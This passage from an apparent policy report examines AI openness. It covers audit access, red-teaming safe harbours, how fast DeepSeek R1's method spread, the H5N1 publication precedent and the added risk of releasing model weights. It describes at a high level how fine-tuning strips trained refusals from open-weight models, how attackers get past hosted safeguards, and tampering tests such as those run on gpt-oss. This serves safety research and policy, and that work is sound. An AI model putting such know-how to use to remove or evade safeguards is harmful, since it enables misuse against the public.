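| Fine-tune the model to find hidden skills | Only if the provider offers it | Yes | Yes |
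| Examine training data, methods and internal test results | No | Only if the developer also discloses them | Only if the developer also discloses them |
| Continue after the developer withdraws access | No | No | Yes |
| Copy the model | No | No | Yes |

Supervised access also has risks. An auditor could reconstruct part of the model from some numbers that a server might return, such as certain products of weights and internal activity. An auditor who works for several companies may also carry knowledge from one to another. Casper, Ezell and colleagues answer that employees already pose a similar risk, since AI companies regularly hire researchers from each other. They add that confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules work tolerably well in financial auditing, but concede that nobody has yet designed an interface flexible, complete and secure enough for every kind of audit.

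*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access should be the minimum for any audit, because the results show how the system behaves and the same test works on any model. A developer can easily improve this access by letting auditors switch off filters or try a version without trained refusals.

How much access an audit needs probably depends on how new the model's abilities are. Charnock and colleagues propose that auditors be able to query the model and see basic information for a minor update, and have full supervised access when a model's abilities jump sharply. Under the EU code, evaluators should get "appropriate" access, which the code doesn't define, and at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had at most about a quarter of that time.

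### Researchers and independent testers

Academics need similar access for research other than audits. In 2023, Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager examined what researchers would need from structured access, meaning controlled use of a model through an interface that offers more than the public one. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites their work as part of the evidence that existing interfaces lack the depth and flexibility that many kinds of research require. For instance, researchers may need the base model, the version before a developer trains it to act as an assistant. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) notes that a developer can provide this through an interface without releasing the weights. Researchers also need older versions to study how abilities grow, but companies often withdraw them.

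Current programmes that support academic access to AI seem to put more effort into making access affordable than into deepening it. *After the Award* (2026) examined ten such programmes, run by companies, universities and public bodies. Several, including a University of Toronto award for using Claude, provide credits, which pay for more queries but do not give researchers access to the model's internals.

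Testers who work without a company's invitation may break its terms of use, which can forbid the attempts to get past safeguards that testing requires. The company can then close their accounts or threaten to sue. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they follow rules for reporting flaws responsibly. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension, perhaps with universities or other independent bodies deciding who qualifies.

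An attacker could pretend to be a researcher, so companies would need some vetting or a way to review suspensions afterwards. But a safe harbour adds little to proliferation, since it gives testers no capability that a paying customer lacks. Unlike invited audits, it also lets people test a model without being chosen by the developer.

### Does the argument reach the weights?

Auditing a particular model mostly does not require downloading its weights. Supervised access can in principle support the same tests, and the auditor needs the developer's documents either way.

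The case for releasing weights is stronger when the aim is research in general. Solaiman and colleagues note that interpretability research, the study of how models work inside, often requires access to weights. They also warn that a developer who selects researchers by field may exclude someone who would make an unexpected contribution. DeepSeek's publication of the R1 weights let independent researchers do safety work on a model near the frontier without asking the company's permission. Such research needs some capable open-weight models, but that does not mean every developer should publish its weights.

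Publishing weights also means the developer can't withdraw a critic's access, which matters most where no law guarantees access to auditors. Casper, Ezell and colleagues expect developers to limit auditors' access unless the law stops them. But weights, unlike a risk assessment, let the recipient use the model's dangerous skills as well as examine them, and the developer can't take them back, which it can give as a reason for withholding them.

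## Does publishing capability research speed proliferation?

Readers of a research paper get less than people who download weights, because they have to rebuild whatever the paper describes. But a paper can still help a capability spread. The argument for holding back capability research, meaning research that makes AI systems able to do more, has four premises:

1. The paper contains knowledge that other people lack.
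2. Missing knowledge is what holds them back, rather than a lack of computing power, data or practical skill.
3. They would not soon discover it themselves.
4. People who want to do harm gain more from it than people who defend against them.

If the first three premises are true, publication speeds proliferation. The argument also needs the fourth, because a capability that spreads mostly to defenders could make everyone safer.

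### Who gains from a paper

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, listed the factors that decide whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. They considered only deliberate misuse and left out the economic and scientific benefits of openness, so a paper that their analysis finds more helpful to attackers than defenders may still be worth publishing.

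How much publication helps attackers depends partly on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or by learning it from one another. It also depends on whether they read and understand the paper, and how much of what they need it contains. Attackers may also be able to turn a published defence into an attack, for example by studying a detector's design to learn how to avoid it.

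People of middling ability gain the most from published research. Suppose that applying a paper takes less skill and fewer resources than discovering its contents. The paper then helps only people who can apply it but could not have made the discovery themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone". Where it lies depends on what the researchers publish. A scientific insight helps strong teams that had not quite reached it. Code helps weaker teams, since strong ones could write their own from the paper. Weights help people who cannot afford the training.

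Defenders, too, may already have the knowledge or be unable to use it. How much they gain also depends on how many people will work on a solution once they know of the problem, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to put in place. A company can fix its own website in one step. But when a researcher published in 2003 a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building.

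### How fast DeepSeek's method spread

DeepSeek's R1 provides unusually good evidence of how quickly other teams can use a published method. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI released a comparable model, o1, in 2024 but kept its training method secret. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1's weights and described how it trained the model in a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

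The central step is a form of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The model writes a group of answers to a question whose solution is known, and a simple program marks each one. The training software then calculates how much better or worse each answer did than its group:

advantage = (reward for the answer − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

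Suppose the model writes 16 answers and four are right. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1, so the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. An answer's advantage is its score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, which is about 1.7 for each right answer and −0.6 for each wrong one. The software then adjusts the weights to make answers like the right ones more likely. Nobody has to write out solutions or judge the reasoning.

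DeepSeek described this procedure and the order of its training stages but did not release the training data or detailed settings, as Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) noted in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, a survey of attempts to reproduce the model.

Some teams began almost at once. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had put a small version, *TinyZero*, online by 24 January. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. It learned to check and revise its attempts, while a model with 500 million weights only guessed. The work cost about $30, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI research team claims to reproduce DeepSeek core technologies for $30*. The team also tried multiplication but nothing close to R1's full range, so the $30 paid for a small-scale test of the idea rather than a copy of R1.

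Matching DeepSeek's results on a larger model took about two months. A team from ByteDance and two universities applied DeepSeek's published algorithm to Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and at first scored 30 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). DeepSeek had scored 47 starting from the same model. In *DAPO*, dated 17 March 2025, the team suggested that DeepSeek might have left out critical details, and described the fixes that raised its score to 50.

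One fix raised the score from 42 to 50 by replacing questions that the model always got right or always got wrong with more useful ones. All answers to such a question get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Another fix raised the score from 30 to 36 by ignoring answers that ran past the length limit, which the software had been marking down even when the reasoning was sound. The team published its code and data, so later teams did not have to find the same fixes.

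DeepSeek's particular algorithm may not have been essential. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), also from March, describes a project that used an older algorithm and beat DeepSeek's score from the same starting model in a tenth of the training steps. Perhaps the most valuable lesson for readers was that automatically marking answers right or wrong works on a large scale, and DeepSeek could hardly have left that out of a paper on the subject.

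These results support the premise that the paper contained knowledge other teams lacked, but give less support to the premise that knowledge was the main obstacle. The ByteDance team also needed computing power, expertise and a good model to start from, which Alibaba had already published. DeepSeek reportedly spent about $5 million training the large model behind R1, and the researcher Nathan Lambert estimated the company's yearly running costs at $500 million to more than $1 billion. If nobody had published a strong base model, far fewer readers could have used the paper.

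The replications also mainly measured performance in mathematics and programming. They show how fast teams can acquire a general method, but not whether anyone used it to do something dangerous.

### The paper or the weights?

DeepSeek published the method and weights for its R1 model together, and other teams used both. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes how Hugging Face's Open-R1 project set out to repeat DeepSeek's work in stages. One stage trains a smaller model on worked answers generated by R1, so it depends on having R1. Another trains a model by reinforcement learning without R1 and depends mainly on DeepSeek's published method.

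Several teams tried one approach or the other on versions of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights, which allows a rough comparison.

| Who trained the model | How | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance and partners, first attempt | Reinforcement learning as published | 30 |
| DeepSeek | Reinforcement learning | 47 |
| ByteDance and partners, final version | Reinforcement learning with their own fixes | 50 |
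| DeepSeek | 800,000 examples, mostly of reasoning by R1 | 72.6 |
| AM project | 1.4 million examples, with reasoning by R1 | 72.7 |
| Light-R1 project | About 79,000 examples of reasoning by R1 | 73.0 |

Teams that trained models on R1's answers did much better than teams that repeated its reinforcement learning, and Light-R1 needed fewer than 80,000 examples. The projects did not all start from the same version of Qwen2.5 or test their models in the same way, but these differences can't easily explain a gap of more than 20 points. In the first few months, access to R1 probably did more than the paper to spread R1's level of skill to smaller models. Teams could also get that access without the weights, by collecting answers from a hosted service.

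The paper may matter more in the long run. A model trained on R1's answers mostly learns what R1 can already do, but a laboratory that understands the method can apply it to a stronger base model and go beyond R1.

### Would others have found it anyway?

DeepSeek's success is evidence that secrecy does not protect a method for long. OpenAI kept o1's training secret, but DeepSeek had a comparable model by January 2025. Alibaba had also released a reasoning model, QwQ, in 2024. The R1 paper probably saved laboratories like these some months of work, while a small university group might have waited much longer for the method without it.

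The value of a head start falls over time. If a group has a constant chance of finding a substitute, at a rate of *λ* per year, the probability that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−*λt*). Commey (2026) uses this formula for the release of models in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, and it works equally well for papers. With *λ* = 1, the group would take a year on average to find a substitute. The probability that publication leaves it better off is then 61% after six months but only 14% after two years. For a strong laboratory that would need three months on average, the probability falls to 14% after only six months. Few researchers, however, have any way to estimate *λ* for a paper they are about to publish.

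Measures of overall progress do not show how much published research speeds proliferation. The ByteDance team passed DeepSeek's score in half as many training steps, which is a rapid improvement in method, though a step can take more compute in one project than in another. Downloadable models can trail hosted ones by as little as two months, but that lag also depends on other ways skill spreads, including copying other models' answers, researchers changing jobs and independent discovery.

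Researchers sometimes defend publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this defence. They advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, since every group could use the same excuse. This is a good way to choose a professional norm, but it is less helpful to a single laboratory whose rivals will publish regardless. By withholding its work, that laboratory would lose the benefits of openness and slow hardly anyone.

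### Why software security may be a poor guide

People who find a flaw in a program usually warn its maker, wait for a fix and then publish. This often helps defenders more than attackers, because programmers can typically fix the flaw within weeks, the fix removes the problem completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway.

AI researchers borrowed the practice of delayed disclosure from computer security in 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to write fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model to show that the delay was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that security researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a flaw.

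Shevlane and Dafoe objected that much AI misuse exploits social habits, which a software update cannot fix. Criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This worked because people recognise one another by voice, a habit that would be disruptive to give up. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but a phone company would have to monitor private calls and would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also use only the outputs that get past a detector. The makers of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, found that articles which had passed their detector once were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector was trained on many of them.

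The defenders in such cases are often large technology companies whose many AI researchers could have made the discovery themselves, so these companies learn less from a paper than a small group of criminals does. Shevlane and Dafoe reasoned from examples, without measuring outcomes, and tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

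Since 2020, AI models have become good at finding flaws in software. The comparison with software security therefore works better now, but only for disclosing individual flaws, which software makers can fix once they know about them. A paper on how to train a model to find flaws gives makers no single thing to fix, and its readers can keep finding new flaws.

### The H5N1 papers

Biologists faced a similar choice in 2011. H5N1, a bird flu virus, rarely infects people but kills about 60% of those with known infections. The true rate may be lower, because this figure omits people who never saw a doctor. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin each altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for humans.

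The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review the manuscripts. In December 2011 the board unanimously advised the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the general findings without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. Board members explained in an article reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) that the finding alone would warn the world that the virus could adapt to mammals, while the details might help someone start a pandemic.

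In March 2012 the board reversed itself. It voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper, and 12 to six to support publication of Fouchier's with some clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. The revised papers suggested that the mutations did not make a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. Knowing the mutations might help health officials spot dangerous strains in the wild. And if the United States withheld the information, other countries might become less willing to cooperate on flu.

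The board's earlier plan had also proved unworkable. Board member Ken Berns said there was no good international system for sending the details to people who needed them, and no agency willing to run one (quoted in Holtcamp 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*). According to CTV News, export-control laws would have made it impossible to share the details once the journals had removed them. One member said the board would have preferred to stand by its original advice. Because at least some members favoured an alternative that was no longer workable, the reversal is weak evidence that full publication was the best choice.

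The six dissenters believed that Fouchier's details could be misused in the near term, because his altered virus seemed as lethal as the original. They also doubted the benefits of publication. Wild viruses might evolve differently, so watching for the laboratory mutations could distract health officials, and existing surveillance was too slow to catch a new strain before it spread. One dissenter, Michael Osterholm, complained in a leaked letter that the board had heard a one-sided case and had not been briefed on surveillance. He also revealed that Fouchier had since found a mutation that made it much easier to produce a transmissible virus.

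Both sides accepted that the work had dangerous uses, but they disagreed about whether the papers gave an attacker enough information to misuse it and whether defenders could act on the findings. Nobody could settle either question from the manuscripts alone, because the answers depended on the skills of unknown attackers and the quality of surveillance in many countries.

### Safety research that raises capability

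Some research makes models safer and more capable at once. DeepSeek intended R1's final round of training to make the model more helpful, less harmful and better at reasoning. Research on how models work internally may have the same effect, since a developer who understands why a model makes mistakes can also make it more useful. Other safety research produces something an attacker could use directly. For example, researchers built Grover, a generator of fake news, to study defences against fake news.

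The case for withholding research that improves both capability and safety is that a rival can adopt the first improvement and ignore the second. Commercial pressure makes this likely, because customers notice a more capable model at once and may never notice a safer one. If safety researchers need the leading developers to have time to spare, as Bostrom's argument about races implies, publishing such work could reduce that time.

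The case against secrecy is that a safety technique protects the public only if the companies building powerful models use it. Developers have not disclosed how they filtered their training data, which has already made filtering harder for others to adopt. Secrecy also means fewer people can find mistakes in the research.

If a paper on a safety technique also offers an ordinary gain in capability, the case for publishing it is stronger than the case for secrecy. Companies already have strong reasons to look for such gains and will probably find them, but they have weaker reasons to look for the safety technique, so withholding the paper would mainly delay the safety technique. Secrecy is easier to justify if the gain in capability is large and unexpected and the benefit to safety is small. Researchers can sometimes share the safety benefit without the capability gain, for instance by publishing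 a test that detects a fault but not the training method that removes it and improves the model generally.

### Delay, omission and named recipients

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind already had a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals (*Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*, 2025). The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). The embargo applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI, according to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). In the same extract, a current researcher said they could not imagine the company now publishing its papers on the transformer, the design behind most modern language models.

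The reported motive was to stay ahead of competitors. Such an embargo slows outsiders just as one for safety would, but the company has no particular reason to spend the six months helping defenders prepare. The length of the delay depends on how close outsiders already are to making the discovery themselves. If a team like ByteDance's needed two months to apply the paper, the embargo would make it finish after eight months instead of two. A team that was about to make the discovery itself would lose almost no time.

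Delaying a paper for safety helps only if someone uses the time to prepare. Commey cites work by Arora, Telang and Xu on how long to wait before disclosing a software flaw, where the delay gives the vendor time to write a fix. A general training method has no equivalent vendor, so a laboratory that delays a paper should be able to say who will prepare and what they will prepare for.

Leaving out details slows weaker teams more than strong ones. The ByteDance team made up for DeepSeek's omissions within two months, but a less experienced team might have stayed at 30 points. Omissions also make a paper harder to check, because a researcher who gets a worse result cannot tell whether the claim was wrong or the paper left out a necessary setting. Withholding details works best when the dangerous part is small and few honest readers need it.

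Sharing the details with named recipients lets some people check the work or build defences while the public gets only the findings. *Science* agreed to cut Fouchier's paper only if the government produced a written plan for giving the details to "all those responsible scientists who request it". A list that long would have been hard to vet, and any recipient could have leaked the details. Grover's makers tried a simpler version by sending the larger model's weights to researchers who asked by email, then released the weights to everyone several months later. Leading AI developers already give outside testers confidential access to models, and could share a sensitive paper through the same arrangements if they agreed the terms beforehand.

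The US government began working on such a system for the H5N1 details only after the manuscripts were finished, when controlling them was already difficult. In March 2012 it adopted a policy that moved the review of risky biological research to when scientists apply for funding. But this policy and its successors cover only research that the government funds (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). A similar rule for AI would miss the research that companies pay for themselves.

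## What publishing model weights adds to the risk

The argument against publishing the weights of a dangerous model requires three premises to be true: nobody can recall the weights, users can remove the safeguards, and the people who would misuse the capability could not already get it elsewhere. Being unable to recall a model matters only if it can do harm, and removing its refusals does not help an attacker if the model lacks the relevant skill or if a web search would have worked as well.

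### Nobody can recall the weights

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with about 120 billion weights. In a review of technical problems with open-weight models, Casper and colleagues put its downloads from Hugging Face at more than 3 million a month. If OpenAI found a dangerous flaw, it could not withdraw those copies, and products that other companies have built on the model would keep the flaw until those companies chose to update them.

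Limiting who may download a model offers little protection, because people can pass copies on by peer-to-peer file sharing. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites Meta's release of its first LLaMA model in March 2023 as evidence that developers can hardly enforce such limits.

Permanence matters more because developers don't know everything about a model when they release it, and people keep finding ways to get more out of the same weights. Casper and colleagues note that a little further training, or letting a model reason for longer, can raise its performance well above what the developer advertised. A test before release therefore measures what people can do with the model at that time, and somebody may find a much better way of using it a year later. The systems an attacker would target may also be better protected by then, so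 the danger won't necessarily grow.

A developer can't take back model weights once it has published them, but if it hosts the model instead, it can still publish the weights later. This is a reason for caution when the evidence about a model is poor, though waiting also disadvantages the people who would have used it.

Even if a developer keeps its weights private, somebody could steal them and release them permanently. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. They warned that data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, and that some security improvements would take years.

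### How long safeguards last

A downloaded model has only the safeguards in its weights, which are mostly trained refusals, and further training can remove them. Researchers often measure resistance to this in training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after the model processes a small batch of examples. Casper and colleagues report that attackers have consistently needed only dozens of steps to undo the best safeguards added after a model's main training. Inventors of methods designed to resist such attacks often report resistance to thousands of examples, but when other researchers attack these methods, the strongest last only several hundred steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

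Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) reach a similar judgement in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight GLM models, so it is not the work of opponents of open release. The paper reports that as few as ten training examples have been enough to defeat leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident, since fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

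Tse and colleagues point out that one professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered copy for anyone to download. This creates a risk even though many users have neither the skill nor the wish to remove safeguards themselves. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The developer of the original model can't easily find these copies. Watermarks, which are invisible marks that identify a model, can become undetectable after common modifications, and a site such as Hugging Face has far too many models to test each one thoroughly.

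Hosted models are also vulnerable. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past the safeguards of AI systems at a high rate, and customers have used hosted fine-tuning to override refusals. With a hosted model, though, the provider may notice the attack, close the account and repair the fault. Attackers can also study an open-weight model to find weaknesses that a similar closed model shares.

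Further training may remove a model's safeguards even if the model resists manipulative prompts. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and found it potentially more robust against manipulative prompts than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI added that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however robust they are.

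### Testing the worst case

A developer that tests only the version it plans to release learns how often the model refuses, but not what it could do for someone who removed the refusals. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore built altered versions of gpt-oss at OpenAI before its release. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and at least $1 million to spend on computing power, who could train the model further but could not train one like it from scratch.

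Researchers reduced a model's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly 0% while keeping its general ability. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking.

One biology test asked for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so its score did not measure what it knew. The altered version scored higher than experts, who got about 20%. But it did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, a more practical skill, even after extra training for that task.

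Wallace and colleagues compared these results with OpenAI's o3, a hosted model that the company had judged below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web browsing.

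The extra training for hacking had little effect. The original model had never refused these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up on good ideas. On simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. On professional-level puzzles, Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each to solve 75% of them. Someone searching program code in private could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

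OpenAI released gpt-oss after its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High level in biology, chemistry or hacking, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

This is unusually good evidence for a release decision, but OpenAI was judging its own product. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open-weight models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated those models and overstated what gpt-oss added. On the other hand, they used little training data and simple tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model than they did. Later measurements show that the hacking results are out of date as a guide to newer models.

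Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used a similar test in 2026 before releasing two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that it trained versions of the models to comply with harmful requests and then tested them on weapons and hacking. These versions gave no new help with either and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested the models early, including FAR.AI, which looked for dangerous skills in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research, which looked for deception and sabotage. None of the four found that the models would add meaningfully to the risk from existing open-weight models.

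The published account of Inkling gives these conclusions without the scores behind them. It also describes training the models only to stop refusing, whereas OpenAI also trained for the dangerous skills themselves, so the Inkling test is weaker evidence about what a well-funded attacker could achieve. Thinking Machines concluded that a developer can't treat refusals as a durable safeguard for an open-weight model.

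Few developers have reported testing what happens when someone tampers with their model. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten widely downloaded open-weight model families from 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, but only OpenAI reported a tampering test. Others may have run tests without reporting them. There is no standard test, and researchers measure the effort of an attack in different units, such as training steps, words of training text or computing power, so their results are hard to compare.

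### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If further training can remove a refusal, it may be safer never to teach the model the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They trained some on ordinary text and others on the same text without documents on dual-use biology, which could help with either medicine or weapons. The strictest filter removed between 8% and 9% of the documents. A more selective filter used a small AI classifier to recheck some of the suspect documents, a step that took less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

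The filtered models performed much worse on the target biology. When a test presented each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not noticeably decline.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times the resistance of the best safeguards added after training. Further training on unrelated text also did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid one of the leading alternative safeguards.

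O'Brien and colleagues did not claim that this would stop a determined attacker. Their training runs took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and anyone who can run 100 training steps can probably run thousands. They thought good training material might be harder to get than computing power. The documents and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to create, and these were fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous material. But nobody yet knows how much work an attacker would need to put into such material, or how effective it would be.

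Filtering did not work as a safeguard when the researchers put the missing knowledge in the prompt. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well on 1,000 biology questions when each question came with a passage that contained the answer. A second safeguard, called circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, and models with both safeguards resisted using the passages. But no combination of safeguards held when the researchers both trained the model further and supplied the passages.

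How serious this failure is depends on what the model adds to the document. O'Brien and colleagues note that an attacker who has found the right paper can read it without a model. But a novice may not know which paper to look for or how to apply it. Casper and colleagues suggest that a model without knowledge of biology may also be worse at searching for biological information, as a person would be. They knew of no direct test of this on large models.

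The Deep Ignorance models were also small and not very capable, and the researchers measured their knowledge with multiple-choice questions. OpenAI got a less encouraging result with a larger model, gpt-oss. It cut several sources of biological text from the training data by about half, but gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this cut. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because halving the text on a subject is much milder than removing it.

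In November 2026, Tse and colleagues still described filtering as one of the most durable defences, and cited several studies that found it far more resistant to further training than safeguards added later. They also said that researchers have not established which training material produces which abilities. Thinking Machines raises the possibility that a model with strong general reasoning could work out some of what the filter removed.

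Filtering works well for subjects that depend on particular facts, such as the conditions for a laboratory procedure. It has worked less well against general behaviour, such as producing abusive language. Hacking may be especially difficult to filter, because it uses much of the same knowledge as ordinary programming and repairing software. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. The good results in biology therefore give developers little reason to expect that filtering will also work for hacking.

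### Marginal risk

Even if a model has a dangerous skill and no lasting safeguards, publishing it changes little if attackers can already get the same help. Kapoor and colleagues call the change that a release does make its marginal risk. They define this as the extent to which open-weight models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or existing technologies, such as web search. They propose assessing it in six steps:

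1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences, which may be technical, such as spam filters, or legal.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to this risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
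6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They compared seven earlier studies of misuse with these steps and found six incomplete. Those six did not show on their own that open-weight models had made anyone less safe, though they were not necessarily wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues examined two cases and reached opposite conclusions. One concerned sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photo-editing software had made this possible for years, but people could now fine-tune an open-weight image model to depict a particular person and share it with users who had no special skill. Many such models run on a laptop or phone. Developers of closed models can block these requests, but users can easily get around the blocks in open-weight models. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable and the possible defences weak. This case remains some of the clearest evidence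 that publishing weights can cause harm. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

In the other case, finding flaws in software, they judged the marginal risk to be low. Attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the new models too, and there was no evidence in early 2024 that criminals had successfully used open-weight models for this purpose. The method was sound, but the judgement would hold only for a limited time because it assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools.

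The added risk also depends on the attacker. A spy agency with its own experts may gain almost nothing from a model that is very useful to a small criminal group. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) argues that developers often don't state which attacker they are assuming. Zhang proposes that they specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and available time before they begin testing. Otherwise two developers can both report a low marginal risk while assuming very different attackers.

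### How far downloadable models lag in hacking

Comparing the best open-weight models with earlier closed ones is one way to see what attackers already have. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as leading closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

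AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak code. It chose these from a set of 96 so that it could compare new models with old ones. Eighteen tasks were suitable for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for people with one to three years' experience, 19 for those with three to ten years and eight for experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each.

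For the other kind of test, AISI built simulated computer networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack without help. One, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed models with similar results on the narrow tasks** | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier |
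| **Progress through The Last Ones** | As far as Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier | Less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |
| **Cost of a 100-million-token run** | $46, against $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $1.19, against $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6 |
| **Cost per narrow task, where both models always succeeded** | $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6 | $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |

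GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the network attack and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the results on narrow tasks because it has only a few networks to test on. These networks have no human defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success on them does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

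However, AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it did not try hard to get the best out of them. Its cost figures are estimates based on the developers' advertised prices, although it ran the open-weight models through other providers. The results cover only hacking, and they do not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump that AISI saw in two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026. They also predate GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in stages.

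CAISI's separate tests of GLM-5.2 support the main finding. CAISI judged the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which implies the same four-month lag that AISI found on its narrow tasks. It compared the model's overall ability to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Kimi K3.1 Pro had a much shorter lag on a general index, but it is a newer model and the index mostly measures other skills, so this does not show that the lag in hacking has shrunk as much.

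An open-weight model can add risk even if it lags four months behind a better closed model that attackers can already use. An attacker who uses the closed model has to get past its filters and risks losing the account. The open-weight model removes those obstacles once someone has removed its refusals, and it may also cost much less. On the tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro was about 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5, so an attacker could make dozens of attempts with it for the price of one with the closed model.

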